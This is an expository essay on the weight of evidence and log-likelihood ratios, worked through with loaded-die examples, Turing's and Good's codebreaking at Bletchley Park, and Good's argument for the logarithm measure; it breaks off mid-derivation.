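# Calibrated Log-Likelihood Ratios and the Weight of Evidence: Two Hypotheses

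## Odds, likelihood ratios and Bayes' rule for two hypotheses

The weight of evidence measures how strongly an observation favours one of two hypotheses over the other. It is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the first hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the second is true. Alan Turing and his statistical assistant I. J. Good used it in codebreaking during the Second World War. Forensic scientists, doctors and speaker-recognition engineers now use the same quantity, usually calling it the log-likelihood ratio.

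Outside textbook problems, nobody knows the two probabilities exactly, so the log-likelihood ratio that a laboratory or computer program reports comes from a model that may be wrong. A reported value is calibrated when it equals the log-likelihood ratio of the report itself. For example, a calibrated system reports the value 3 about 20 times (e³) as often in cases where the first hypothesis is true as in cases where the second is. A reader can then use the reported value without correcting it. Explaining why requires odds, a version of Bayes' rule and some arithmetic with logarithms.

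### A loaded die and a fair one

Suppose that exactly one of two hypotheses, H1 and H2, is true. *Weight of Evidence*, Good's survey of the subject, uses a die as a simple example. Under H1 the die is loaded and shows a six one third of the time. Under H2 it is fair and shows a six one sixth of the time.

Turing's wartime paper *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (published in 2015) defines the probability of an event on certain evidence as the proportion of cases in which one may expect the event given that evidence. P(E | H1) is the probability of an observation E given that H1 is true. For the die, P(six | H1) = 1/3 and P(six | H2) = 1/6. The reversed expression, P(H1 | six), is the probability that the die is loaded given that it has shown a six, and it can't be calculated from those two numbers alone.

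A simple hypothesis fixes the probability of every possible observation. Both hypotheses about the die are simple if we record only whether each throw shows a six. If we recorded the exact face, H1 would not be simple, because it does not specify how often the loaded die shows a two or a five. A composite hypothesis covers several simple ones, as in "The die is loaded, to some unknown degree."

The likelihood ratio (LR) is the probability of the evidence under H1 divided by its probability under H2. For a six it is (1/3)/(1/6) = 2. For any other face it is (2/3)/(5/6) = 4/5, which slightly favours the fair die because it is below 1.

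Suppose someone throws the die twelve times and gets six sixes. If the throws are independent, the likelihood ratio is 2⁶ × (4/5)⁶, or about 16.8. The probabilities of the count give the same ratio. A loaded die gives exactly six sixes in twelve throws about 11 per cent of the time, and a fair die about 0.66 per cent of the time. The result is fairly unusual on either hypothesis, but the comparison depends only on the ratio.

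### Bayes' rule in odds

Whether the thrower should now believe that the die is loaded also depends on where the die came from. Odds are convenient for taking this into account. If a hypothesis has probability p, its odds are p/(1-p). A probability of 1/2 gives odds of 1 (evens), 2/3 gives odds of 2, and 9/10 gives odds of 9. The probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds.

Suppose that the die came from a hat of 101 dice, only one of them loaded. The initial odds of H1 are then 1 to 100. Turing derived the rule for updating odds by counting cases, and the same method works here. In 606 draws, each followed by one throw, we would on average draw the loaded die 6 times and throw a six with it twice. We would draw a fair die 600 times and throw a six 100 times. After seeing a six, we can ignore the throws that gave other numbers, so the odds that the die is loaded are 2 to 100, or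 1 to 50. The six has doubled the odds, and this factor of 2 is its likelihood ratio.

The algebra is no longer than the counting. Bayes' rule for each hypothesis separately is

P(H1 | E) = P(E | H1) × P(H1) / P(E)

P(H2 | E) = P(E | H2) × P(H2) / P(E)

Dividing the first line by the second removes P(E), the awkward term, since it requires the probability of the evidence averaged over both hypotheses. Because exactly one hypothesis is true, P(H2) = 1 - P(H1), and the ratios of probabilities that remain are odds:

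final odds of H1 = likelihood ratio × initial odds of H1

Many authors call the initial odds "prior" and the final odds "posterior". The number that multiplies the initial odds is the Bayes factor. Good (1979), in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II*, credited Turing with the expression "factor in favour of a hypothesis", to which later writers added Bayes's name. When both hypotheses are simple, the Bayes factor equals the likelihood ratio. The factor is the same whatever the initial odds (Kass and Raftery, 1995, *Bayes Factors*), so two people who disagree about the contents of the hat can still agree on the factor for the throws.

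Their conclusions may still differ a great deal. Someone who starts from even odds and sees six sixes in twelve throws ends with odds of 16.8, a probability of about 94 per cent that the die is loaded. Someone who knows that the hat held 100 fair dice and one loaded die ends with odds of 0.168, a probability of about 14 per cent, and is right to think the die is probably fair.

### Taking logarithms

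Taking the natural logarithm of both sides of the odds rule turns the multiplication into addition. Good writes this as "initial log-odds plus weight of evidence = final log-odds". The log-odds of a hypothesis are the logarithm of its odds, which is zero when its probability is one half and negative when its probability is lower. The weight of evidence is the logarithm of the Bayes factor, and a positive weight favours H1.

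The base of the logarithm sets the unit. Natural logarithms give nats and base-10 logarithms give bans, a name that Turing's group took from the town of Banbury. A deciban is a tenth of a ban, and one nat is about 4.34 decibans. Each six gives 0.693 nats, or almost exactly 3 decibans, in favour of the loaded die. Any other face gives -0.223 nats, or just under 1 deciban against it. Six sixes and six other faces together give 18.06 - 5.81 = 12.25 decibans, or 2.82 nats.

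To turn log-odds x, in nats, back into a probability, undo the logarithm and then undo the odds:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(-x))

This is the sigmoid function. For the die from the hat, the initial log-odds are -4.61 nats and the throws add 2.82, giving -1.79. The sigmoid of -1.79 is 0.14, as before. In decibans the sum is -20 + 12.2 = -7.8, so the evidence is 7.8 decibans short of the 20 needed to reach even odds. Eight sixes in twelve throws would be just enough.

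| Factor | Nats | Decibans | Probability of H1, starting from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/5 | -0.22 | -1.0 | 44.4% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 5/4 | 0.22 | 1.0 | 55.6% |
| 2 | 0.69 | 3.0 | 66.7% |
| 2.72 | 1 | 4.3 | 73.1% |
| 4 | 1.39 | 6.0 | 80.0% |
| 5 | 1.61 | 7.0 | 83.3% |
| 8 | 2.08 | 9.0 | 88.9% |
| 10 | 2.30 | 10 | 90.9% |
| 16.8 | 2.82 | 12.2 | 94.4% |
| 20 | 3.00 | 13.0 | 95.2% |
| 100 | 4.61 | 20 | 99.0% |
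| 1000 | 6.91 | 30 | 99.9% |

For evidence against H1, the weight has the opposite sign and the probability is 100 per cent minus the value shown. The last column applies only when the prior odds are even.

### When weights add and when they do not

Adding the twelve weights requires the throws to be independent under both H1 and H2, which they are. If the die is loaded, a six on the first throw doesn't change the probability of a six on the second, and the same is true if the die is fair.

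Turing illustrated Bayes' rule with a man who may have died of heart failure. The initial odds on heart failure are 1 to 4, and the evidence is that the man died in his bed (4.3 decibans), his father died of heart failure (3.8), and his bedroom was on the ground floor (10). Turing said he had made up the statistics. The weights total 18.1 decibans. Subtracting 6 for the initial odds leaves 12.1, or odds of about 16 to 1 in favour of heart failure. Adding the weights assumes that sleeping on the ground floor and dying in bed are independent among men who die of heart failure, and also among men who die of other causes. If bad hearts had kept some of these men both downstairs and in bed, the total would count some of the evidence twice.

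Dependent evidence needs conditional weights. The general rule is

weight of E and F = weight of E + weight of F given E

where the second term compares P(F | E, H1) with P(F | E, H2). If a friend who watched the throw confirms that it was a six, and neither observer ever makes a mistake, the friend's report has probability 1 under both hypotheses once the first report is in. Its conditional weight is zero. Kass and Raftery apply the same decomposition to a whole data set, writing the log probability of the data under a hypothesis as a sum of terms, one per observation, each conditional on the observations before it. The log Bayes factor is the difference between the two sums.

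A composite hypothesis can make throws statistically dependent even when they are physically independent. Let H1 now be that the die is loaded, with equal chances that it shows a six one third of the time or one half of the time. Good (1950) showed in *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* that the Bayes factor for a composite hypothesis is the average of the factors for its components, weighted by each component's probability given the composite hypothesis. A first six has a factor of 2 under the milder loading and 3 under the heavier, so its factor for H1 is 2.5. It also raises the odds of the heavier loading, given H1, to 3 to 2, so a second six has a factor of 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.6. Together the two sixes give 2.5 × 2.6 = 6.5, which equals the average of 2² and 3², in agreement with Good's result. Doubling the weight of the first six would instead give a factor of 6.25.

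For six sixes in twelve throws, the Bayes factor is about 34 for the heavier loading alone and about 25 for the equal mixture. It falls to 18.5 if the mixture gives the milder loading a probability of 0.9. The Bayes factor for a composite hypothesis therefore depends partly on a judgement about its components, which a likelihood ratio between two simple hypotheses does not need. Kass and Raftery see this as both good and bad, because it lets the analyst use outside information but requires a choice even when the analyst has none.

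Turing met the same difficulty with the Vigenère cipher, in which a repeating key sets how far to shift each letter of the message. To find one letter of the key, he compared "the key letter is B" with "it is not B". The second hypothesis covers 25 possible letters, so successive cipher letters are not independent under it. Turing added their weights anyway, conceding that assuming independence was not quite correct but calling it a useful approximation.

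### Wrong models and missing hypotheses

The term "log-likelihood ratio" (LLR) covers the natural logarithm of any likelihood ratio, including one computed from a mistaken model. "Weight of evidence" means the value that follows from the true probabilities. Suppose the loaded die shows a six one third of the time but an analyst believes it does so half the time. After six sixes in twelve throws, the analyst's LLR is 3.53 nats, or 15.3 decibans, while the weight of evidence is 12.2 decibans. Noé, Nautsch and colleagues (2025), in *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex*, make this distinction for machine learning, where a classifier's likelihoods come from fitted models that may not match the true distribution of the data.

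Another error is to assume that one of the two hypotheses must be true. In his 1950 book, Good considered a die drawn from a hat of eleven, one of them loaded, and asked what number of sixes in 60 throws would be the most convincing evidence for the loaded one. The answer is 60, because every extra six raises the odds, and 60 sixes would be worth about 181 decibans against the fair die. Good called the mistake of choosing 20, the number expected from the loaded die, "the fallacy of typicalness". But anyone who saw 60 sixes in a row would stop trusting the description of the hat. The likelihood of each six would be 3 times as high for a die that always shows a six as for the loaded die, which amounts to 286 decibans over 60 throws.

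Turing gave the same warning about three messages that each had V in the 17th place and G in the 18th. He guessed that the initial odds of a general rule requiring this were about 1 in 5,000,000, multiplied them by 676³ (there are 676 pairs of letters), and got odds of about 60 to 1 in favor of the rule. He then called the argument to some extent fallacious, because it left out every possibility between a fixed rule and pure chance, such as a rule that held only on that day.

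### How much the weight can vary

Even with the right model and the right pair of hypotheses, a weight of evidence can favour the wrong hypothesis. A loaded die fails to show a six two thirds of the time, so a single throw will usually lower the thrower's belief that it is loaded, as Good remarked. Longer runs mislead less often. In twelve throws with k sixes, the total weight of evidence for the loaded die is about 3.98k - 11.63 decibans, so three sixes barely favour the loaded die and fewer favour the fair one. A loaded die produces two sixes or fewer in about 18 per cent of such runs, and a fair die produces three or more in about 32 per cent.

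The total therefore varies from one repetition to the next. Its mean is its average over many repetitions, and its variance is the average squared distance from that mean. A normal distribution is a symmetrical, bell-shaped curve completely determined by its mean and variance. About 68 per cent of its values lie within one standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of the mean.

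## Weight of evidence: from Peirce to Turing and Good

The weight of evidence developed over about two centuries. Different people contributed the odds form of Bayes' rule, the logarithm, the name and the unit, and several of them worked without knowing of the others.

### Hume, Laplace and Peirce

*The Accumulation of Imprecise Weights of Evidence* (Good, 2003) begins its short history of the idea with David Hume. Hume argued in 1748 that testimony can establish a miracle only if the testimony's being false would be more miraculous than the miracle itself. Even then, he said, we should subtract the weaker side from the stronger and believe only as firmly as the remainder allows.

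Hume gave no numbers, but his deduction amounts to subtracting decibans. Suppose the initial odds of an event are 1 to 1,000,000, which is 60 decibans against it. A witness would certainly report the event if it happened, and would falsely report it one time in 1,000 when it did not. The report provides 30 decibans of evidence for the event, which leaves 30 decibans against it. Good thought that Hume was groping towards a qualitative version of the idea, and that Laplace, writing on the probability of testimony in 1820, almost explicitly anticipated the Bayes factor.

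In *The Probability of Induction*, Charles Sanders Peirce (1878) used "chance" for what we now call odds, and considered the logarithm of the chance as a measure of how strongly one ought to believe something. The logarithm is suitable because, on his account, belief ought to be proportional to the "weight of evidence", so that two independent arguments for a conclusion produce the sum of the beliefs that each would produce alone.

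Suppose that two people each answer a yes-or-no question correctly three times out of four, and that they make their mistakes independently. If yes and no were equally probable before anyone answered, one person saying yes gives odds of 3 to 1 on yes, and both saying yes gives odds of 9 to 1, or a probability of 90 per cent. If the initial odds on yes were 1 to 9, the two answers only raise them to even. The number 3 is a likelihood ratio, 3/4 divided by 1/4, and its logarithm measures the evidence from one answer. That logarithm also measures the proper degree of belief only when the initial odds are even.

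Good argued in 1981 that a mistake had kept Peirce from the correct definition. The philosopher Isaac Levi thought Peirce had made a different mistake. Good's 1985 survey mentions the disagreement but does not explain either view. Levi pointed out that Peirce opposed Bayesian reasoning and had partly anticipated Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who assessed a statistical test by how often it leads to each kind of error.

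In his reply to the survey's discussants, Good took up Levi's point and credited Peirce with a special case of the weight of evidence, expressed in non-Bayesian terms. He related the two approaches through a test that rejects H1 with probability α when it is true and accepts it with probability β when it is false. Learning only that the test accepted H1 gives a factor of (1-α)/β in favour of H1. If both error rates are 1/4, the factor is 3, the same as Peirce's chance for one of the answers above.

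Peirce, who thought of a probability as a frequency, did not recommend the method. He presented the adding of logarithms, which he called "balancing reasons", as an argument that people who see probability as a degree of belief might use. He then gave a counterexample. Someone hides one bean from a bag under a thimble, and we try to judge its colour by drawing other beans from the bag, looking at each one and putting it back. Peirce objected that if every black bean drawn were an independent argument that the hidden bean is black, an excess of 20 black beans over white ones would justify the same belief whether we had drawn 20 beans or 2,000.

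Peirce rightly called that conclusion absurd, but it comes from treating the draws as independent. They all depend on the unknown mixture in the bag, so the weight of each draw must be conditional on the draws before it. If every mixture is equally probable at the start, drawing 20 black beans and no white ones makes the odds 21 to 1 that the hidden bean is black. After 1,010 black beans and 990 white ones, the odds are 1.02 to 1.

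Peirce concluded that describing a state of belief takes two numbers, the probability and the amount of knowledge behind it. In 1921 John Maynard Keynes used "weight" for something like the amount of knowledge, which grows with any relevant evidence, whichever hypothesis it favours. Good used the word for the balance of evidence between the two hypotheses.

### Wrinch, Jeffreys and "support"

Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys published the odds form of Bayes' rule in 1921, in a paper on the principles of scientific inquiry, without using the terms "odds" or "Bayes factor". In 1936 Jeffreys called the logarithm of the Bayes factor "support", but he did not use that name in his book *Theory of Probability* three years later. In the book he always set the initial odds to 1, so the logarithm of the factor equals the final log-odds.

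In *A List of Properties of Bayes-Turing Factors*, Good complained that this obscured the issue. A reader who always starts from even odds has no reason to distinguish the factor from the final odds. Good guessed that Jeffreys wanted fixed rules of inference that did not depend on anyone's personal judgement.

At an econometrics congress in 1970, Jeffreys said that statisticians had taken fifty years to appreciate his work with Wrinch, and he predicted that philosophers would need another fifty.

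### Turing's factor and its units

Turing had the same theorem by 1940 or 1941, apparently by working it out himself. When Good told him that it was essentially an application of Bayes' theorem, Turing answered, "I suppose so." Turing did not know that statisticians called P(E | H) the "likelihood". Good thought this was fortunate, because otherwise Turing might not have called the ratio the "factor in favour" of a hypothesis, a phrase whose meaning is clear at once. Turing also did not know that Peirce had written about the weight of evidence, which the codebreakers called the "score" or "decibannage".

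According to Good's 1979 note, Turing was the first to see the value of naming the units of weight of evidence. He used "natural ban" for natural logarithms and "ban" for base 10, and he modelled "deciban" on the decibel. "Ban" alludes to Banbury, where printers produced tens of thousands of large sheets for a procedure called Banburismus. Turing's section entered weights of evidence on these sheets in decibans.

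### Banburismus

Banburismus was used by Hut 8, the section of Britain's codebreaking centre at Bletchley Park that worked on German naval messages. The German navy enciphered these messages on the Enigma, a machine whose rotating wheels changed the substitution with every letter typed. The operator chose three wheels from a set of eight and put them in the machine in some order, which allowed 336 arrangements. The Bombe, an electromechanical machine that searched for the settings, took about 20 minutes to test one arrangement, or 112 hours to test them all. *The Secret Life of I. J. Good* (Zabell, 2023) explains that Banburismus could often identify the right-hand wheel. That left 42 arrangements, which one Bombe could test in about 14 hours.

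The method started from pairs of messages that might have been enciphered with the same sequence of wheel positions. The codebreakers said two messages were "in depth" when they were written one above the other so that each column held letters enciphered at the same position. Two cipher letters in a column then match exactly when the original letters match, so the codebreakers could count the matches between the original texts before they could read either message.

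Matches are more common in real language than in random letters because some letters are more common than others. The chance that two independently chosen letters match, which Turing called the repeat rate, is the sum of the squares of the letter frequencies. The American cryptologist William Friedman had published it in 1922 as the "index of coincidence". The repeat rate is 1/26 for 26 equally frequent letters. Zabell gives about 1/15 for English and 1/17 for naval Enigma messages.

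*Bayes at Bletchley Park* (Simpson, 2010) also reports that Hut 8 used 1/17. Simpson got a rate of 1 in 13.1 from modern letter counts for ordinary German, and he presumed that the lower rate came from a large sample of naval messages. Let H1 be the hypothesis that the messages are correctly aligned and H2 the hypothesis that they are not. Each column then has one of two weights.

| Column | Probability under H1 | Probability under H2 | Factor | Decibans |
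|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters match | 1/17 | 1/26 | 1.53 | 1.85 |
| Letters differ | 16/17 | 25/26 | 0.979 | -0.093 |

Simpson's example has an overlap of 32 letters with 7 matches. The matches contribute 12.9 decibans and the 25 other columns subtract 2.3, which leaves 10.6 decibans, a factor of 11.5. The operators' indicators had already shown that two of the three wheels started in the same positions, which left 50 possible alignments, up to 25 places to either side. The initial odds were therefore 1 to 49, or -16.9 decibans. Adding the 10.6 decibans gives -6.3, or odds of 1 to 4.3, which raises the probability of this alignment from 2 per cent to 19 per cent.

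The weight of evidence depends heavily on the repeat rate. With the rate for ordinary German, the same seven matches would have given a factor of 44 and brought the odds on the alignment almost to evens. An analyst who used that rate would have reported 16.5 decibans, but if the rate for naval German was really 1/17, the correct figure was 10.6.

Turing simplified the arithmetic by subtracting a fixed amount for every column of the overlap, whether it matched or not, and adding a larger score for each match. This avoided counting the columns that differ. At a match rate of 1/17, the amount subtracted is 0.093 decibans per column and the score for a match is 1.94. Seven matches in 32 columns give 13.6 - 3.0 = 10.6, as before.

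He also improved on the comparison between "this alignment" and "some other alignment". If N alignments are equally probable at the start and their factors are f₁ to f_N, the probability of any one of them is its factor divided by the sum of all the factors. If the other 49 alignments in Simpson's example had factors averaging 0.8, the probability of the best one would rise from 19 to 23 per cent.

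### Why long repeats mattered

Counting single matches was too weak for messages as short as these, which Zabell puts at 200 letters or fewer. Turing judged the value of Banburismus in advance by calculating the expected weight of evidence, the average weight when a given hypothesis is true. For single matches in a correct alignment it is

(1/17) × 1.85 - (16/17) × 0.093 = 0.021 decibans per column.

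A correct alignment with a full overlap of 200 letters would give 4.2 decibans on average, or about 0.021 per letter. The analyst needed 16.9 decibans just to reach even odds, which would take about 800 letters. In a wrong alignment, the average is -0.018 decibans per letter. Turing had noticed that the two averages are nearly equal and opposite when the evidence per observation is small.

Long repeats provided the extra evidence. When the same common word falls in the same place in both messages, it produces several matches in a row. Turing illustrated this with two messages about convoys. If matches were independent, an isolated run of four would be 5.2 times as probable in a correct alignment as in a wrong one, which is worth 7.2 decibans. If counts from real messages showed that words like "eins" (one) made such runs ten times as common as independence implies, a run would be worth 17.2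 decibans, enough to overcome the initial odds by itself.

Turing needed the true frequency of runs of each length, and he explained how to get it in *Paper on Statistics of Repetitions* (2015), another of his wartime papers. He imagined writing a large set of deciphered messages around a circle, copying the circle and comparing the two at every rotation. A sequence of letters that occurs n times in the material produces n(n-1)/2 repeats, so the repeats could be found by counting sequences instead of making the comparisons. Punched-card machines could sort the sequences alphabetically.

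One correction was necessary, since a repeat of seven letters also contains four overlapping repeats of four letters. If M_r is the number of repeats of length r counted in this way, the number that are exactly r letters long is

N_r = M_r - 2M_(r+1) + M_(r+2).

The frequencies for wrong alignments follow from the rate of 1/26. Turing then assumed that once a column fails to match, the repeats before it don't affect the chance of repeats after it. Each run therefore has its own weight, and the score of an alignment is the sum of the weights of its runs minus the penalty for the overlap. He gave no weights for repeats of eight letters, because in practice they were almost certain to be genuine.

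The staff punched each message into a Banbury sheet, one hole per letter, and slid one sheet over another above a light. Holes lined up where letters matched. The entries in decibans had one decimal place until Good, who arrived in May 1941, suggested rounding them to whole numbers of half-decibans. This made most scores single digits. He calculated that the rounding would lose little expected weight of evidence. He told Banks (1996), in *A Conversation with I. J. Good*, that the change must have halved the time the work took.

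A correct alignment helped identify the right-hand wheel. Each wheel had a notch, and when the right-hand wheel reached its notch, the middle wheel also moved. The notch's position differed among the first five wheels. Suppose one message started with the right-hand wheel at A and another with it at H, while the other two wheels started in the same positions. If the first message, from its eighth letter onwards, is in depth with the second, the middle wheel did not move between A and H. Only wheel 2 has a notch there, so it was not on the right. Enough pairs of messages could eliminate most of the candidates. Hut 8 gave up the method in September 1943, when it had enough fast Bombes to manage without it.

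### Scoring a guess at the text

*The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* contains a smaller problem in which every weight can be checked. A crib is a guess at part of the original text. In Turing's example, the cipher shifts each letter along the alphabet by the sum of three digits, with every digit equally common, and the analyst doesn't know where the message begins in the long series of digits. A correct crib implies shifts that such sums could easily produce.

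Of the 1,000 combinations of three digits, 75 add up to 13, but only one adds up to 0. A shift of 26 brings a letter back to itself, and three combinations add up to 26, so four combinations give a shift of 0. If the crib is wrong, every shift has a probability of 1/26, or about 38.5 in 1,000. A shift of 13 therefore has a factor of 75/38.5, or 1.95. Turing enciphered the word AMBASSADOR with a random key and then scored it as a crib.

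| Crib | Cipher | Shift | Combinations in 1,000 | Turing's score in half-decibans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | N | 13 | 75 | 6 |
| M | Y | 12 | 73 | 6 |
| B | X | 22 | 21 | -6 |
| A | L | 11 | 69 | 5 |
| S | N | 21 | 28 | -3 |
| S | X | 5 | 21 | -6 |
| A | I | 8 | 45 | 1 |
| D | Q | 13 | 75 | 6 |
| O | H | 19 | 45 | 1 |
| R | H | 16 | 69 | 5 |

The total is 15 half-decibans, a factor of 5.6, which turns initial odds of 2 to 1 against the crib into nearly 3 to 1 in its favor. Turing's table has a small error, since the exact score for a shift of 5 or 22 is -5.3, which should round to -5. Without rounding, the total is 16.8 and the odds are nearly 3.5 to 1. When Turing tried the same crib on cipher letters chosen at random, it scored -33, a factor of about 45 against it.

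Scoring a crib took about a minute. The full test required trying 91 hypotheses about one component of the cipher and looking each up in a catalogue, so it made sense to discard the bad cribs first.

### Two thresholds

Good credits Turing with a rule for deciding when to stop gathering evidence. The analyst adds up the evidence as it arrives, accepts H1 when the total reaches an upper threshold, rejects H1 when it falls to a lower one, and otherwise gathers more.

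In the loaded-die example with thresholds of 20 and -20 decibans, any sequence of throws that ends at the upper threshold is at least 100 times as probable for the loaded die as for the fair one. Adding up the probabilities of all such sequences shows that a fair die reaches that threshold with probability at most 1 in 100. By the same argument, a loaded die reaches the lower threshold with probability at most 1 in 100.

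Turing also saw how to estimate the number of trials in advance. A throw of the loaded die gives 0.357 decibans on average, so the total should reach 20 in about 56 throws. A fair die averages -0.306 decibans a throw, so the total should reach -20 in about 65. An experimenter who fixed the number of throws beforehand would need roughly 140 to keep both error rates to 1 per cent. The rule takes fewer throws on average because it stops early when the evidence is strong.

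Abraham Wald in the United States and George Barnard in Britain independently invented this method for their own wartime work, and it became known as sequential analysis. Barnard published in 1946, and Wald in papers from the mid-1940s and a book in 1947. Turing had not worked out the theory of how the running total moves between the thresholds, and Good acknowledged that Wald took that part much further.

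Good told Banks that during the war he described the use of Bayes factors to Barnard in confidence, at Barnard's home in London. Barnard replied that he was using essentially the same method for the Ministry of Supply, to choose between two lots of manufactured goods. Barnard later had no memory of the conversation, so Good is the only source for the story, but the publications are enough to show that Barnard and Wald had the method.

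Edward Simpson's team at Bletchley Park, which worked on the Japanese naval cipher JN 25, also used thresholds. The cipher replaced words with five-digit code groups, all divisible by 3, and then added a number from a secret table to each. The team guessed one of the added numbers, subtracted it from a column of intercepted groups and checked whether the results were known code groups. If the guess was wrong, a particular code group turned up with a probability of 3 in 100,000, even among results that were all divisible by 3. A code group that made up one in 500 of the groups in real messages therefore gave a factor of about 67, or 18 decibans, in favour of the guess.

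Simpson's team turned the factors into two-digit scores that clerks with no mathematical training could add in their heads. Unidentified groups had a true factor slightly below 1, but the team scored them zero to save time. It set two thresholds by experience, one for confirming a guess and one for sending it on for closer study. Setting them too low let too many wrong numbers into the table, and setting them too high slowed the work.

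Good took the approach to the section that attacked Tunny, the German army's teleprinter cipher, in 1943. The statistical attack there began with a search for the one correct pair of wheel settings among 1,271, so the evidence had to overcome initial odds of about 31 decibans.

### Publishing a secret method

Turing published none of this because he was busy with computers after the war. Good wrote the first draft of *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* in 1946, and Turing, their Bletchley colleague Donald Michie and the mathematician Max Newman read it. According to Zabell, Cambridge University Press rejected the book, and Good set it aside until Michie encouraged him to try again in 1948. By the time it came out in 1950, Good had returned to secret work at the successor to Bletchley Park.

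Good left the word "ban" out of the book's account of the units because it would have pointed to Banburismus. He wrote that Turing had suggested borrowing bels and decibels from acoustics and electrical engineering. Good called the logarithm of the odds "plausibility", as the biologist J. B. S. Haldane had suggested. He could discuss sequential tests openly because Wald and Barnard had published on them, and he remarked that the tests were not limited to quality control.

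In 1965 Good wrote a list of fourteen theorems about Bayes factors for the National Security Agency's technical journal. The agency marked it "unclassified" but did not release it until 2011, after a freedom-of-information appeal. The list is the clearest record of who found what. Good credited Turing with adding independent weights, with the results for normally distributed weights, and with showing that the expected weight for a true hypothesis is positive and the expected factor for a false one is 1. He credited himself with the general rule for averaging the factors of a composite hypothesis, though Turing had noticed a special case. He also objected to calling the logarithm of the factor "information", because the codebreakers had used the logarithm long before Claude Shannon published his theory of communication in 1948.

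Britain began to allow accounts of its wartime codebreaking in 1974. Good first said publicly that he had worked at Bletchley Park when he gave a lecture in April 1976. The Cabinet Office had to clear the printed version, which doesn't describe how the ciphers were broken. His caution was sensible. Gordon Welchman, who had headed a neighbouring section, lost his American security clearance after he published a book in 1982 about that section's work without submitting it for review.

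Good's 1979 *Biometrika* note on Turing's statistics mentions Banburismus but describes it only as an important classified process. Zabell points out that the note's headings, from Bayes factors to repeat rates, follow the steps of the attack on Enigma, though to an outsider the note looks like a loose collection of simple results. Good's 1985 survey, first given as a talk in 1983, discusses the deciban sheets and Turing's part in the theory more openly. The British government released Turing's own paper in 2012, the centenary of his birth.

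The secrecy probably helps explain why others kept finding the same quantity, although Good's 1950 book was available. In 1952 the philosophers John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim proposed a measure of "factual support" that is an increasing function of the weight of evidence. It equals the difference between the probabilities of the evidence under the two hypotheses, divided by their sum, so a Bayes factor of 2 gives a support of 1/3. In 1969 the engineer Myron Tribus defined "evidence" as the logarithm of the Bayes factor.

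Marvin Minsky and Oliver Selfridge came closest to Good's formulation. In a 1961 paper on learning in random networks, they used the same logarithm and, independently, the same name, "weight of evidence". It appeared in the proceedings of a London symposium on information theory, which also contain a paper by Good on weight of evidence and false alarms.

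## Good's argument for the logarithm, and the objections to it

Good argued that anyone who accepts a few modest premises has to measure evidential support by the logarithm of the Bayes factor. He published a derivation in 1960 and a short version in his 1985 survey. Philosophers have since questioned the premises and defended several rival measures.

### The derivation

Good began with a jury. Good could not see how anything could matter to the weight of the evidence except its probability if the accused is guilty and its probability if the accused is innocent. The weight W is therefore some function f of two numbers:

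W = f(P(E | H1), P(E | H2))

The initial probability of guilt is not one of them. It enters through the next premise, which is that the weight and the initial probability together determine the final probability:

P(H1 | E) = g(W, P(H1))

If two pieces of evidence have the same weight, they must lead from the same initial probability to the same final probability. The likelihood ratio is the final odds divided by the initial odds, so it must also be the same for both.

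The converse, that equal likelihood ratios mean equal weights, requires the weight to vary continuously with the two probabilities. Otherwise f could interleave their decimal digits, so that 0.50 and 0.25 become 0.5205. This number depends only on the two probabilities and determines the likelihood ratio, so it satisfies both premises. But probabilities of 0.20 and 0.10, which have the same ratio, give 0.2100. A continuous function cannot encode two numbers in one like this. If f is continuous, W depends only on the likelihood ratio, and it must increase with the ratio if more weight means more support for H1.

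Many functions rise with the likelihood ratio, including the ratio itself. Good chose among them by requiring weights to add, like weights in the scales of Themis, the Greek goddess of justice, with favourable evidence in one pan and unfavourable evidence in the other. Successive likelihood ratios multiply, so the weight φ of a likelihood ratio must satisfy

φ(r × s) = φ(r) + φ(s)

This equation leaves little freedom in choosing φ. Suppose a factor of 10 is worth 10 decibans. Ten factors of 2 multiply to 1,024, which lies between 10³ and 10⁴, so 10φ(2) lies between 30 and 40 decibans and φ(2) lies between 3 and 4. A hundred factors of 2 multiply to about 1.27 × 10³⁰, which narrows φ(2) to between 3 and 3.1, and a thousand narrow it to between 3.01 and 3.02. Only the logarithm fits every such calculation, and only its unit remains to be chosen.

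### Rivals on the same throw

The simplest alternative measures compare the final probability of a hypothesis with its initial probability. The philosopher Paul Horwich suggested both the difference P(H1 | E) - P(H1) and the ratio P(H1 | E)/P(H1) in 1982, and J. L. Mackie had used the ratio in 1963. The table gives the values of both measures, as well as the Kemeny-Oppenheim measure and the weight of evidence, for a single six, which has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of the loaded die.

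| Initial probability | Final probability | Difference | Ratio | Kemeny-Oppenheim | Weight in decibans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/101 | 2.0% | 0.010 | 1.98 | 0.33 | 3.0 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 0.167 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 3.0 |
| 90% | 94.7% | 0.047 | 1.05 | 0.33 | 3.0 |

The difference and the ratio change with the initial probability even though the throw is the same. A laboratory that reported either would need to know what the reader believed beforehand.

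The difference between the final and initial probabilities adds over successive pieces of evidence, because the final probability after one piece is the initial probability for the next. The logarithm of their ratio adds for the same reason, so additivity does not rule out either measure. Good objected that neither depends only on the weight of evidence. He considered three shifts in the probability of a hypothesis, from 1/2 to 3/4, from 3/4 to 1, and from 0.9 to 1.15. The difference is 1/4 each time, but the last shift is impossible. That case is less damaging than it looks, since no evidence could produce such a shift. The other two make a stronger objection, because the first requires a likelihood ratio of 3 and the second requires proof.

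The ratio has a similar defect, because it can never exceed 1/P(H1). Proving a hypothesis with an initial probability of one half gives a ratio of only 2. Rolling one six with the die from the hat gives a ratio of 1.98 in favour of its being loaded, although the die is still almost certainly fair.

Crupi, Tentori and Gonzalez (2007), in *On Bayesian Measures of Evidential Support*, turned this kind of comparison into a requirement that conclusive evidence for a hypothesis count for more than any inconclusive evidence, and conclusive evidence against it count for less. Of the eight measures they collected from the literature, including the difference and the ratio, only the Kemeny-Oppenheim measure met this requirement.

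That measure, the difference between the two likelihoods divided by their sum, is a simple function of the weight of evidence. Dividing top and bottom by P(E | H2) gives (LR - 1)/(LR + 1), and in nats LR = e^W, so

(e^W - 1)/(e^W + 1) = (e^(W/2) - e^(-W/2))/(e^(W/2) + e^(-W/2)) = tanh(W/2)

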